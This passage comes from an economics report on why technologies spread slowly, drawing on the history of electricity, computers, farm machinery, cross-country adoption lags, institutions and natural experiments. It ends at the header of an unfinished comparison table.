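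Cheap electricity arrived late as well. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the electricity for their own motors, but by 1919 they bought 57% of it from power companies. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper, but power companies also needed permission to build networks across many towns, which they got when state regulators largely replaced local ones. The real price of electricity fell substantially from 1914–17.

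Some of the productivity surge in the 1920s had causes unrelated to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Investment was also booming, so many owners were building new factories anyway. The decade's productivity growth is therefore an upper limit on what electric motors contributed, and their actual contribution was probably much smaller.

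Britain's experience helps to separate these causes. Parliament established a Central Electricity Board in 1926, a national grid quickly followed, and by the late 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because it could adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. This suggests that a lack of know-how caused part of the American delay, though the Board may also have helped Britain catch up.

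British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, much less than in America during the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to education. American high schools produced many workers who could easily learn new routines, while British apprenticeships declined without a good replacement. Britain had also lost export markets and kept the pound overvalued for much of the 1920s, so we can't tell from this comparison how much schooling mattered.

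### Computers and Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*, 2018). This became known as Solow's paradox. Part of the explanation is that computers were not yet widespread in business. David and Wright report that computing and office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services of American business equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and almost 14% in 1990.

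Crafts uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel to divide growth in American output per hour into its sources. All figures are percentage points a year:

| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and using computers, software and telecommunications equipment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Other investment | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Other TFP growth | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
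| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Even during the years of the paradox, computers and related equipment accounted for half of productivity growth and contributed more than steam did at its peak. Part of the difference comes from better measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Without that adjustment, computers' contribution in 1974–90 would be about 0.5 points, still above steam's peak of 0.38. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much from computers.

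The same table gives less support to the expectation that computers will follow the path of electricity. Large gains from reorganising work in the rest of the economy should have raised other TFP growth, but it fell slightly in the late 1990s. The acceleration came from better computers and from firms buying far more of them, and it didn't last. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), a talk based on the joint research. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

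### Investment missing from the accounts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that official statistics are misleading while firms reorganise. To use a new technology, a company has to train its staff, write procedures and redesign its products. This takes labour and creates something of lasting value, but accountants rarely record it as investment. Here is a simple example of a firm with 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods a year:

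| Period | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising the firm | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Two years of reorganisation | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 103 | 1.03 |

During the reorganisation, the firm still produces 100 units' worth a year, counting the new system that ten workers are building, which is worth what it costs. But the accounts leave out the system, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Once finished, the system produces an extra 3 units a year, a fairly ordinary return on an investment of 20 if it lasts ten years. Because the accounts left out the investment, this return looks like a rise in productivity. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

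For a whole economy, the error in growth is approximately

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = h × (growth of unrecorded capital − growth of unrecorded investment)

where h is unrecorded investment as a share of output. If h is 2%, unrecorded investment is growing by 20% a year and the stock of unrecorded capital by 5%, measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. When investment levels off, the stock keeps growing for a while, so the error changes sign. It disappears when both grow at the same rate.

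Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing capital by comparing companies' stock market values with the assets in their accounts. If investors value a dollar of software at several dollars, the researchers infer that the company also has valuable training and procedures that go with the software. But investors also pay more for a company when it has little competition or when they are too optimistic, so the method may overestimate the missing capital.

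In a revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that this correction puts American TFP 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies that official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year between those dates. The correction raises growth before 2004 too, so it can explain less than 0.3 points of the slowdown. The J-curve also makes a late boom somewhat less impressive, because part of the apparent gain is an ordinary return on earlier spending.

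### Farmers who had good reason to wait

Slow adoption can be a sensible choice. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, which yields more than ordinary corn but requires farmers to buy new seed every year. He found that farmers switched fastest where the extra yield was most profitable. Manuelli and Seshadri write in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that his estimates imply hybrids took between 4 and 12 years, depending on the region, to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use.

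Hybrid corn also arrived in some regions much later than in others. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for different soils and climates, and seed companies started with the largest markets. A farmer in Alabama could understand the principle but have no suitable seed to buy. More breeders would have helped, so this part of the delay fits the knowledge-scarcity view, although profit determined where the breeders worked.

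Tractors spread much more slowly. American farms had over 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Some historians concluded that farmers were too cautious. One study of the Corn Belt estimated that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not.

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that tractors spread slowly between 1910 and 1960 because early tractors were less capable and farm labour was cheap. In their model, farmers can rent any equipment and always choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and labour, without delays for learning or borrowing, yet tractors spread as slowly as they did in reality. An average tractor cost about as much in 1955 as in 1920, but its quality more than doubled. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they became more expensive to use when farm wages doubled in the 1940s. If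 wages had stayed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. If quality had not improved, it predicts far fewer still.

Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests how well the model fits. The model shows that a long delay alone is not evidence of ignorance or resistance. It doesn't rule out all friction, and some farmers surely struggled to get a loan. It also takes the improvement in tractors as given. Better engineers could have designed the tractor of 1955 sooner, and more farmers would then have had good reason to buy one.

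### A few famous cases

Historians study steam, electricity and computers because they eventually became important and because their slow start was puzzling. A useful tool that spread within three years attracts little attention, so these three are not a random sample. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a broader study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. This suggests that delays of decades are common, but the sample leaves out inventions that never spread. The measure also omits the years before an invention reaches 10%, which lasted almost two decades for factory motors.

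The length of a delay also depends on the starting date chosen. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and considers the effect of computers quite fast by comparison. But the lag for steam would be about 140 years if he counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 instead of Watt's patent. The boom of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessor and 45 years after the first commercial computers. Three such numbers are weak grounds for concluding that delays are shrinking or for predicting how long AI will take. David and Wright also warn against using the history of electricity as a forecast.

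### Which delays intelligence could shorten

Knowing how to use an invention is knowledge, just as knowing how to build it is. Until the 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity as a convenient way to bring power to a factory. A clever enough adviser in 1885 might have told them to put a motor on every machine and rebuild the factory around the flow of work. Any number of firms can also use the same advice at once. The Ford Motor Company openly explained its assembly methods, and other manufacturers adopted them quickly in the 1920s.

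But much of the advice was available long before the boom, sometimes for free. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide engineers to install them at no charge. Devine reports that power companies had much more success with firms building new factories than with those that already generated their own electricity, because few owners would write off equipment that still worked. The firms building new factories may also have had more ambitious managers, but the difference is still good evidence that old equipment was the binding constraint for many established firms, even when expert help was available.

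Better ideas could have shortened that wait too, if the improvement were large enough. In the earlier example, the owner keeps a factory with running costs of $80 because a new one costs $85 in total. If better engineering reduced the new factory's running costs from $65 to $55, its total cost would be $75, and the owner would replace the old factory immediately instead of waiting for it to wear out. Even then, someone would have had to build thousands of factories at once, and better designs would not have changed the rules that kept power companies small.

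## How technologies spread between countries, and what institutions explain

Most useful ideas are old, published and nonrival, so people anywhere could in principle use them. Yet Johnson (2025) reports in *Nobel Lecture* that average income in the richest tenth of countries is 40 to 60 times as high as in the poorest countries, even after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Technology could contribute to this gap by arriving late, which economists measure as an adoption lag, or by remaining rare after it arrives, which they measure as a low intensity of use.

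Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and newer technologies spread faster. In 2026 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published a larger study. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power, for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years. These are some of their estimates:

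| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G network coverage | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

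Solar power doesn't fit the trend towards shorter lags, probably because it was too expensive for most uses until recently.

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies alone use technologies 44% as intensively as advanced ones. They conclude that the figure is about half (53%), but they appear to have included the advanced economies in that average.

### How to tell late arrival from low use

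For most countries, nobody recorded when the first telephone or lorry came into use. Economists therefore infer the date from how use grew later. In simplified form, they fit this equation to each technology in each country:

log of use = country's level + common trend + effect of income + c × log(years since arrival)

The number c is the same in every country. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. If c is 1, then five years after a technology arrives, the term adds about 20% a year to its use, and after fifty years it adds about 2%. So if two countries have similar incomes, and telephone use is growing much faster in one of them but its growth is also slowing more sharply, telephones probably arrived there later.

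A delay of 20 years moves the whole curve 20 years to the right, while lower intensity moves it down. On a logarithmic scale, a country that uses half as many telephones as another at the same stage stays the same distance below it at every date. A country that starts late eventually almost catches up, because the curve flattens, but a country with low intensity stays behind.

For example, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimate in an earlier draft that the United States adopted merchant ships with engines in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Japan started 33 years after Argentina but later used them more intensively.

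The method often fails, and Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their combinations of country and technology. They dropped estimates that were too imprecise or that dated a country's adoption to more than ten years before the invention. These problems often arise when the records begin long after a technology arrived. The remaining estimates are good enough to show that the internet spread much faster than railways, but the difference between average lags of 45 and 41 years means very little.

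### Earlier arrival and lower intensity

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, compared Western countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest of the world. They found that adoption lags converged while intensity of use diverged. The trends in a 2017 version of Comin and Mestieri's paper, which covers 25 technologies, imply these averages:

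| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Lag in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity in other countries (Western countries = 100%) | 55% | 24% |

To see how much this matters for income, Comin and Mestieri put the trends into a growth model. In the long run, the income gap in their model is

Western income / other income = e^(g × extra lag) × (1 / relative intensity)^1.43

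where g is the growth rate of the frontier and the extra lag is in years. Before the Industrial Revolution g was about 0.2% a year, so an extra lag of 42 years made Western countries only about 9% richer. At modern growth of 2%, the same lag makes them 2.3 times as rich. Much of the early divergence therefore needs no explanation in terms of worsening conditions in poor countries. They were as late as before, but being late had become much more costly.

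In the full simulation, the income gap between Western and other countries widens 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap widened 3.9-fold, so the model produces about three quarters of the increase. Lags account for half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags alone would have narrowed the gap again. If relative intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

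This is a surprisingly good match, given that Comin and Mestieri did not use income gaps to estimate the trends. But it doesn't show that low intensity causes poverty. Their measure of intensity combines the effects of taxes, bad roads, expensive credit, poor skills and anything else that affects how much people use a technology. They say they do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

Causation could also run the other way, since poor people buy fewer cars and telephones. The basic model assumes that a country with half the income uses half as much of each technology. Comin and Mestieri estimated the effect of income from the histories of the United States, Britain and France, and found that 1% more income raised use by 1.6 to 2%. With this correction, intensity still diverged by 0.44% for each year later that a technology was invented, down from 0.50%, so low incomes probably don't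 explain most of the divergence.

The WIPO study finds a slower divergence of 0.29% a year for technologies invented before 1990, and convergence for later ones. The evidence for convergence is weak because it rests on 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, where the data count people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For personal computers and the internet, where the data measure actual use, the table shows averages of 50% and 44%.

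Generative AI reached almost every country at about the same time. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of its worldwide traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. Differences between countries will therefore probably depend on how much people use it and what they use it for.

### Institutions and the deaths of soldiers

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. A country with few tractors usually has few telephones too. This suggests that the main causes affect a country's use of technologies in general, since ignorance of particular machines would make the rankings differ more from one technology to another.

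Institutions are one such cause. Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for research on them, calls institutions inclusive if they give most people economic and political rights, and extractive if they concentrate power and wealth in a small elite. Someone who expects officials to seize a profitable mill has little reason to build one, even if he understands the machinery well.

Railways came to British India without bringing their full benefits. The colonial government ran them to suit British economic interests and used them to move troops against local unrest. During famines in the 1870s, and again in Bengal in the 1940s, the authorities declined to send food by rail, and millions died.

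Rich countries usually have better institutions, but this may be because they can afford better courts. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to separate cause from effect by looking for something that shaped institutions long ago and has no other effect on income today. They proposed the death rates that European settlers would have faced in different colonies. Among soldiers in the first half of the nineteenth century, about 9 in 1,000 died each year in New Zealand, 71 in Bengal, 130 in Jamaica and 483 in Sierra Leone.

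In healthy places Europeans settled in large numbers and demanded property rights and a say in government, usually only for themselves. Where settlers were likely to die, colonial powers sent few people and set up institutions for extracting wealth. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that these institutions often outlasted independence.

The calculation first predicts each country's institutions from its settler mortality, then relates income to the predicted institutions. In Johnson's update, which scores institutions out of six, a doubling of settler mortality is associated with a score about 0.56 points lower and income per person in 2023 about 43% lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, one extra point makes a country about 2.8 times as rich. For example, Chile was more than 11 times as rich as Nigeria at the time of the 2001 paper, which estimates that giving Nigeria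 Chile's institutions could raise its income up to sevenfold in the long run.

Without the African countries in the sample, one point raises income only 1.9-fold. Johnson attributes 50 to 70% of the variation in income between countries to institutions. In a 2000 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues put the share at about three quarters for former colonies.

### The dispute over the death rates

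One objection is that deadly diseases might still make countries poor. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans because they lacked the immunity most local adults had. Local troops serving with the British army died at rates of 11 per 1,000 in Bengal and 13 per 1,000 in Madras, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. This is a good answer for adult deaths, but malaria may still harm children and keep adults away from work.

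A more damaging criticism concerns the data. Albouy (2008) found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had given the other 36 countries rates from elsewhere. Angola, Uganda and three other countries shared a rate from a French campaign in what is now western Mali. Mali's own rate, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, came from an epidemic that killed about half of an expedition in two months. For 16 Latin American countries, Acemoglu and colleagues based the rates on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths.

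Albouy also points out that soldiers on campaign die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks. Acemoglu and colleagues used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor, which makes the link between mortality and poverty look stronger. When Albouy adjusted for this and dropped the 36 borrowed rates, the relationship between mortality and institutions virtually disappeared.

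In their reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) accept that some mortality rates were too high. They capped mortality at 250 per 1,000, which a leading nineteenth-century expert had considered the maximum for the unhealthiest regions. The cap strengthened their results, which then held even for the 28 countries with their own mortality data. They object that Albouy discarded almost 60% of the sample despite other evidence about those places, and that he classified campaigns inconsistently. They add that his result for the small sample depends heavily on one country, Gambia.

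The cap convincingly deals with extreme death rates, but it helps less with borrowed rates, because five countries that share one rate do not provide five independent pieces of evidence. Albouy found that allowing for shared rates noticeably weakened the original results. Institutions probably have a large effect on income, but the data can't support a precise estimate. Better data on death rates also wouldn't show whether settlers affected later incomes only through institutions.

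### Schooling and measured skills

Settlers brought their education as well as their laws. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and three other economists argued that this human capital (knowledge and skills) might matter more than the institutions. They found that a country's level of schooling predicted its later growth better than constitutional limits on its rulers did. They also argued that many poor countries grew first, under dictators who chose good policies, and improved their political institutions later.

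If low settler mortality led to both better courts and better schools, its link with income reflects their combined effect and can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects requires something that changed one without changing the other.

Some evidence suggests that schooling affects diffusion directly. In a version of their study covering 19 technologies in 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn (2006) found that low education levels and a lack of openness to trade largely determined adoption lags, where these lags mattered. But countries that neglect schools often have other problems too, so the estimated effect of education may include some of the effects of those problems.

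Years of schooling are also a poor measure of skill, since a child can attend for years and learn little. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann therefore used international mathematics and science tests to compare 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. A country whose scores were one standard deviation higher, a large difference, grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. After 40 years, that would make it more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Once they included test scores, years of schooling no longer predicted growth.

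This is better evidence that skills matter than school attendance could provide. Still, a fast-growing country can pay for better teachers, and a government that runs good schools may also run good ports and courts, so skills alone probably don't explain the full 2 points.

### Protected firms and know-how

Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott offered a narrower explanation in a 1994 paper on barriers to adoption. Anyone who introduces a better technology must pay for it, and regulations, bribes, strikes or threats from established firms can raise the price. The English wool industry, for example, successfully lobbied for import restrictions to keep out superior Indian cloth. Comin and Hobijn include such barriers in their own model, where the long-run adoption lag is

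lag = k × ln(1 + b)

Here b is the extra cost that barriers add, as a multiple of the normal cost, and k is the same in every country. If barriers that double the cost add 20 years to the lag, barriers that quadruple it add 40. Market size doesn't appear in the formula because a bigger market raises the cost and benefit of adoption equally.

The formula shows how barriers could cause long delays, but not that they did, because an economist who calculates b from the observed lag will always find barriers high enough to explain it. A proper test would need separate evidence of bribes or restrictions. Countries also rank similarly across technologies, which suggests that resistance from particular industries is only part of the explanation, unless the same governments protect established firms in every industry.

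Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, thinks technology can spread slowly even when nobody blocks it. In Project Syndicate's *The Mismeasure of Technology* (2014), he points out that post-apartheid South Africa and other governments promoted schooling, free trade and property rights, yet their economies stagnated. He blames a lack of know-how, meaning the ability to perform a task. He says people acquire it through years of practice and often can't put it into words. For example, the tennis player Rafael Nadal could not teach anyone to return a serve by describing how he does it.

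Much know-how is also divided among the members of a team. Delivering the mail takes many people with different skills. An online shop needs a delivery service and customers with internet access and credit cards. Hausmann concludes that know-how spreads mainly when people who have it move and train others, and that countries progress by adding a few missing skills to those they already have.

In the comments under the article, the economist Jonathan Perraton objects that calling something tacit knowledge merely gives our ignorance a name. Another reader says that a coach could film Nadal and analyse his strokes. Hausmann replies that written rules can help a beginner, as grammar helps someone learn a language, but that fluent speakers no longer rely on them. His distinction is reasonable, but the article gives no measure of how much know-how a country lacks. Without one, economists can attribute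 almost any delay to a lack of know-how, just as they can to barriers. Hausmann's argument is still testable, because it implies that experienced managers or engineers should help a poor country's firms more than manuals do.

### What these explanations imply for the two views

Explanations based on institutions and barriers support the implementation view, because in both, useful methods exist but other people's power or interests prevent their use, as in Fukuyama's city without clean water. The human capital explanation mostly supports it too, because it concerns the skills ordinary workers need to use existing technology. But AI could help more here, since a farmer who can get good advice by phone may need less schooling to use a new fertiliser.

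Know-how is harder to classify. A country without it lacks knowledge, which Romer would call an idea gap. But somebody already has that knowledge, so more invention would not close the gap. On the report's definitions this supports the implementation view, although it also means that much of implementation is a mental skill. Hausmann describes know-how as recognising patterns and responding to them, which is close to what machine learning does. If AI could learn such skills from examples, anyone could copy them without waiting for an expert to emigrate. This would help least with physical skills and with teams whose members have to learn to work together.

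Medicine is a rare case in which knowledge spread widely while institutions changed much less. From the 1940s, new drugs, vaccines and public health measures reached poor countries quickly, often with help from the World Health Organization. Johnson reports that the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries had narrowed substantially by 1980, but the gap in incomes had not. He attributes the persistent income gap to extractive institutions that survived independence.

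This is strong evidence that new knowledge can transform lives in countries with poor institutions without making those countries rich. The effect probably depends on what people must do to use the knowledge. A small team can vaccinate a village in a day, while a factory needs power, suppliers and buyers every day for years. Lower death rates also increased the population, which left less land and equipment per person. This may have held back income per person even where the new medicines made workers healthier.

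### Why catching up is different from leading

None of this shows what limits growth in a country such as the United States. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's long-run growth rate depends only on how fast the world's best technology improves. How late a country adopts technologies and how intensively it uses them determine how far it is behind that frontier. The model takes the frontier's 2% growth as given, so it would fit the history of poor countries equally well whether that growth depended on brilliant researchers, expensive experiments or good patent courts.

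Studies that measure technology use relative to the leading countries also can't detect an implementation problem that those countries share. Comin and Mestieri define intensity of use relative to the Western average, so it is always 100% for Western countries as a group. It would still be 100% if American and European firms all used computers at half their potential.

The estimates for institutions also describe differences in the level of income. If Nigeria acquired Chile's institutions and its income rose sevenfold over 50 years, it would grow about 4 percentage points a year faster during that time. Chile already has those institutions, so it could not get the same gain from them.

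The two kinds of growth are still connected. If frontier growth is 2% a year, a country that adopts every technology ten years late is about 18% poorer than the leaders. If AI raised frontier growth to 10%, the same delay would make it about 63% poorer. So even if a shortage of ideas limits the leading economies, faster discovery would leave countries that adopt technologies slowly much further behind them.

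## Natural experiments with sudden changes in knowledge or institutions

Countries with good courts usually also have good schools, modern equipment and foreign experts, so comparisons between countries rarely show which of these matters most. Natural experiments can show this better. These are events outside the researchers' control that suddenly change one thing for some people, places or industries but not for similar ones. Wars and abrupt policy changes have sometimes given people either new knowledge or new laws while the other stayed much the same.

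Economists usually measure the effect by comparing two changes:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose a new manual reaches weavers but not potters. If the weavers' output then rises by 30% and the potters' by 10%, the manual's estimated effect is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the potters' growth removes the effect of anything that helped both trades equally, such as a new railway. The estimate is right only if the two trades would have grown at the same rate without the manual, and most criticism of these studies concerns that assumption.

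### Technical books in Japanese

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) counts the technical books available in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of them were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and not many more in Japanese. The man who set up Japan's first cotton mill relied on an English book about spinning. He could read Dutch but not English, and translating the book into Dutch took a year.

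Japanese also lacked words for steam engines and railways. From 1862 the government published English–Japanese dictionaries, and its translators built new words for them from Chinese characters. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". The government also paid for much of the translation, because a private publisher could not stop rivals from paraphrasing its books. At least 74% of the translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

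At about the same time, Japan began to export a larger share of manufactured goods. They made up around a quarter of its exports from 1868 to 1883, but about 60% by 1896. To test whether the books were responsible, Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They scored each industry by comparing the wording of 460 English-language manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. An industry scores highly if its manuals and the patents use similar words, which suggests that the inventions of the Industrial Revolution were useful to it. Textile yarn has the highest score, and lead and spices are near the bottom. The score does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, which matters because they may have favoured industries that were already promising.

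Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points a year faster. Over 25 years, that productivity difference compounds to about 35%. In the rest of the world, exports grew 3 points a year more slowly for each standard deviation increase in the score. High-scoring industries had also lagged in Japan between 1875 and 1880, but the relationship reversed around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895.

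This timing is the best evidence that the manuals mattered. Japan opened to trade in 1858 and carried out many of its main reforms of taxes, schools, banks and courts by 1875, but its manufacturing exports did not take off until 1884. However, some of those reforms needed about a decade to have an effect. School became compulsory in 1872, so a child who started at six that year would have been 18 in 1884. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who could pass on the kind of know-how that Hausmann says people cannot learn from books. The dates alone can't separate the effect of the manuals from that of the first educated generation of workers or the foreigners who trained them.

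The comparison with Europe is also less convincing than it seems. Juhász and colleagues find that the link between an industry's score and its exports was 7.8 points stronger in regions where people spoke one of the four leading technical languages than in other regions outside Japan. But the link in those other regions was −7.0 points, so in the leading regions it was only about 0.8. This may be because British inventions were already familiar in the leading regions, while Japan had a century of them to absorb. Even so, almost all the evidence for a large effect comes from Japan.

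### Patents and journals during the First World War

The First World War cut many scientists off from foreign research, but it also gave American firms access to German inventions. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the United States let its firms use German-owned patents without the owners' consent, a practice called compulsory licensing. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare changes in American patenting across areas of chemistry that the licences affected to different degrees. It found that licensing increased American invention by 20%.

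The Act changed the law by permitting American chemists to use German inventions. It isn't obvious that it also changed what they knew, since patents are public and they could already read them. Yet the increase in patenting came in the 1930s, more than a decade after the war, and permission alone should have worked faster. One plausible explanation is that firms learned German chemistry by practising it, and only then improved on it.

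The main doubt about the result is whether invention in the licensed fields would have increased anyway. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany also rose in these fields, by 28%. This suggests that compulsory licences did not discourage inventors, but it could also mean that these fields had become more promising everywhere. Baten and colleagues argue instead that wartime needs led to licensing in fields with worse prospects, in which case the estimates are too low.

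The First World War cut scientists off from research on the other side. It delayed foreign journals and stopped international conferences, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the share of citations going to the enemy camp's recent research fell by about 85%. Citations to its pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

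The study compares scientists who had relied on the best research from the other camp with scientists who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on foreign work, unlike American biologists. After 1914 the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell by about 30% relative to the biologists. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

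The war disrupted science in other ways, but Iaria and colleagues account for many of them. Their results hold when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they allow each field in each camp to change differently over time. More than 6,500 obituaries show that the affected scientists did not die at unusual rates. The effects of losing access to published work are harder to separate from those of losing personal contact, since the boycott also ended visits and collaborations. The results strongly support the assumption in growth models that new ideas depend on access to earlier ones, but they concern papers and patents and don't show how much total economic output fell.

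### Household farming in China

Under collective farming, Chinese villagers worked in teams and shared the proceeds, so a family gained little from working harder. The household responsibility system, introduced from the late 1970s, gave each family its own land to farm and let it profit from whatever it produced beyond the state's quota. Provinces switched at different speeds, so researchers could compare early and late adopters.

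*Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin 1992) used provincial data over time and found that the return to household farming raised total factor productivity and accounted for about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices for crops also raised output, mainly because farmers used more inputs. Other market reforms had very little effect.

Jin, Huang and Rozelle report in *Agricultural Productivity in China* that farm output and productivity grew by 5 to 10% a year between 1978 and 1985. If household farming accounted for half of that output growth, it added 2.5 to 5 percentage points a year, or 16 to 34% over six years. Growth slowed after 1984, as one would expect once every family had switched, so the reform raised output without permanently raising its growth rate.

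This is probably the clearest case of output rising because the rules changed, but knowledge and equipment also changed somewhat. Gao (2017) notes that chemical fertiliser had become indispensable by 1978 and that farmers' use of modern inputs kept increasing during the reform years. Later research that also measured advances in farming technology found that the reform was important but explained less of the increase in output. Provinces that switched early may have been those where collective farming worked worst, in which case Lin's estimate would be too high for the country as a whole.

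### French rule in Germany

From 1792, French armies occupied much of western Germany. They abolished the guilds that controlled entry to trades, ended what remained of serfdom, let peasants buy out their landlords' feudal rights, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. France chose these territories for military and ideological reasons, not because it expected them to industrialise.

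*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compares territories that France occupied with territories it did not. It uses the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, because no good income figures exist. In the main sample of 13 territories west of the river Elbe, 19 years of French rule, the longest period in the data, was associated with an urban share about 12 percentage points higher by 1900. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −3 to +27 points. A second, more precise estimate uses French rule to predict how early each territory reformed. In that estimate, having the reforms in place for 20 more years raised the urban share by about 6 points.

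The raw figures are less impressive as ratios. In 1800, too early for the reforms to have had much effect, the occupied territories had an urban share of 11.8%, compared with 8.5% in the unoccupied ones. By 1900 the shares were 43.6% and 35.6%. The gap grew from about 3 points to 8, but the occupied territories' relative lead fell from 39% to 22%. Towns were growing everywhere, and it isn't clear that they grew proportionally faster in the territories the French had occupied.

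Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that many of the reform dates are wrong. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, reforms had been in force by 1850 for an average of 32 years in the occupied territories and 16 years in the unoccupied territories west of the Elbe. After correcting the dates and leaving out the abolition of serfdom, which they say had already disappeared, Kopsidis and Bromley get averages of 33 and 28.5 years. Most occupied territories were also under French rule for only three to six years. Kopsidis and Bromley attribute Germany's industrial growth to coal instead. The original results hold without the Ruhr, the best-known coal region, but Germany had other coal regions.

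Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, examined hundreds of Prussian counties and found no benefit from French rule after allowing for differences between regions. Most of the occupied counties were in western Prussia, which had more industry before the French arrived. This is a serious problem for the original study, but the concentration of occupied counties in the west also limits what Edwards can show. The French controlled 67 of the 68 counties in the Rhineland and all 33 in Westphalia, so Edwards had almost no unoccupied neighbours to compare them with. The French reforms may have helped, but the German evidence is too weak to show how much.

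### How the effects compare

| Study | What changed | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
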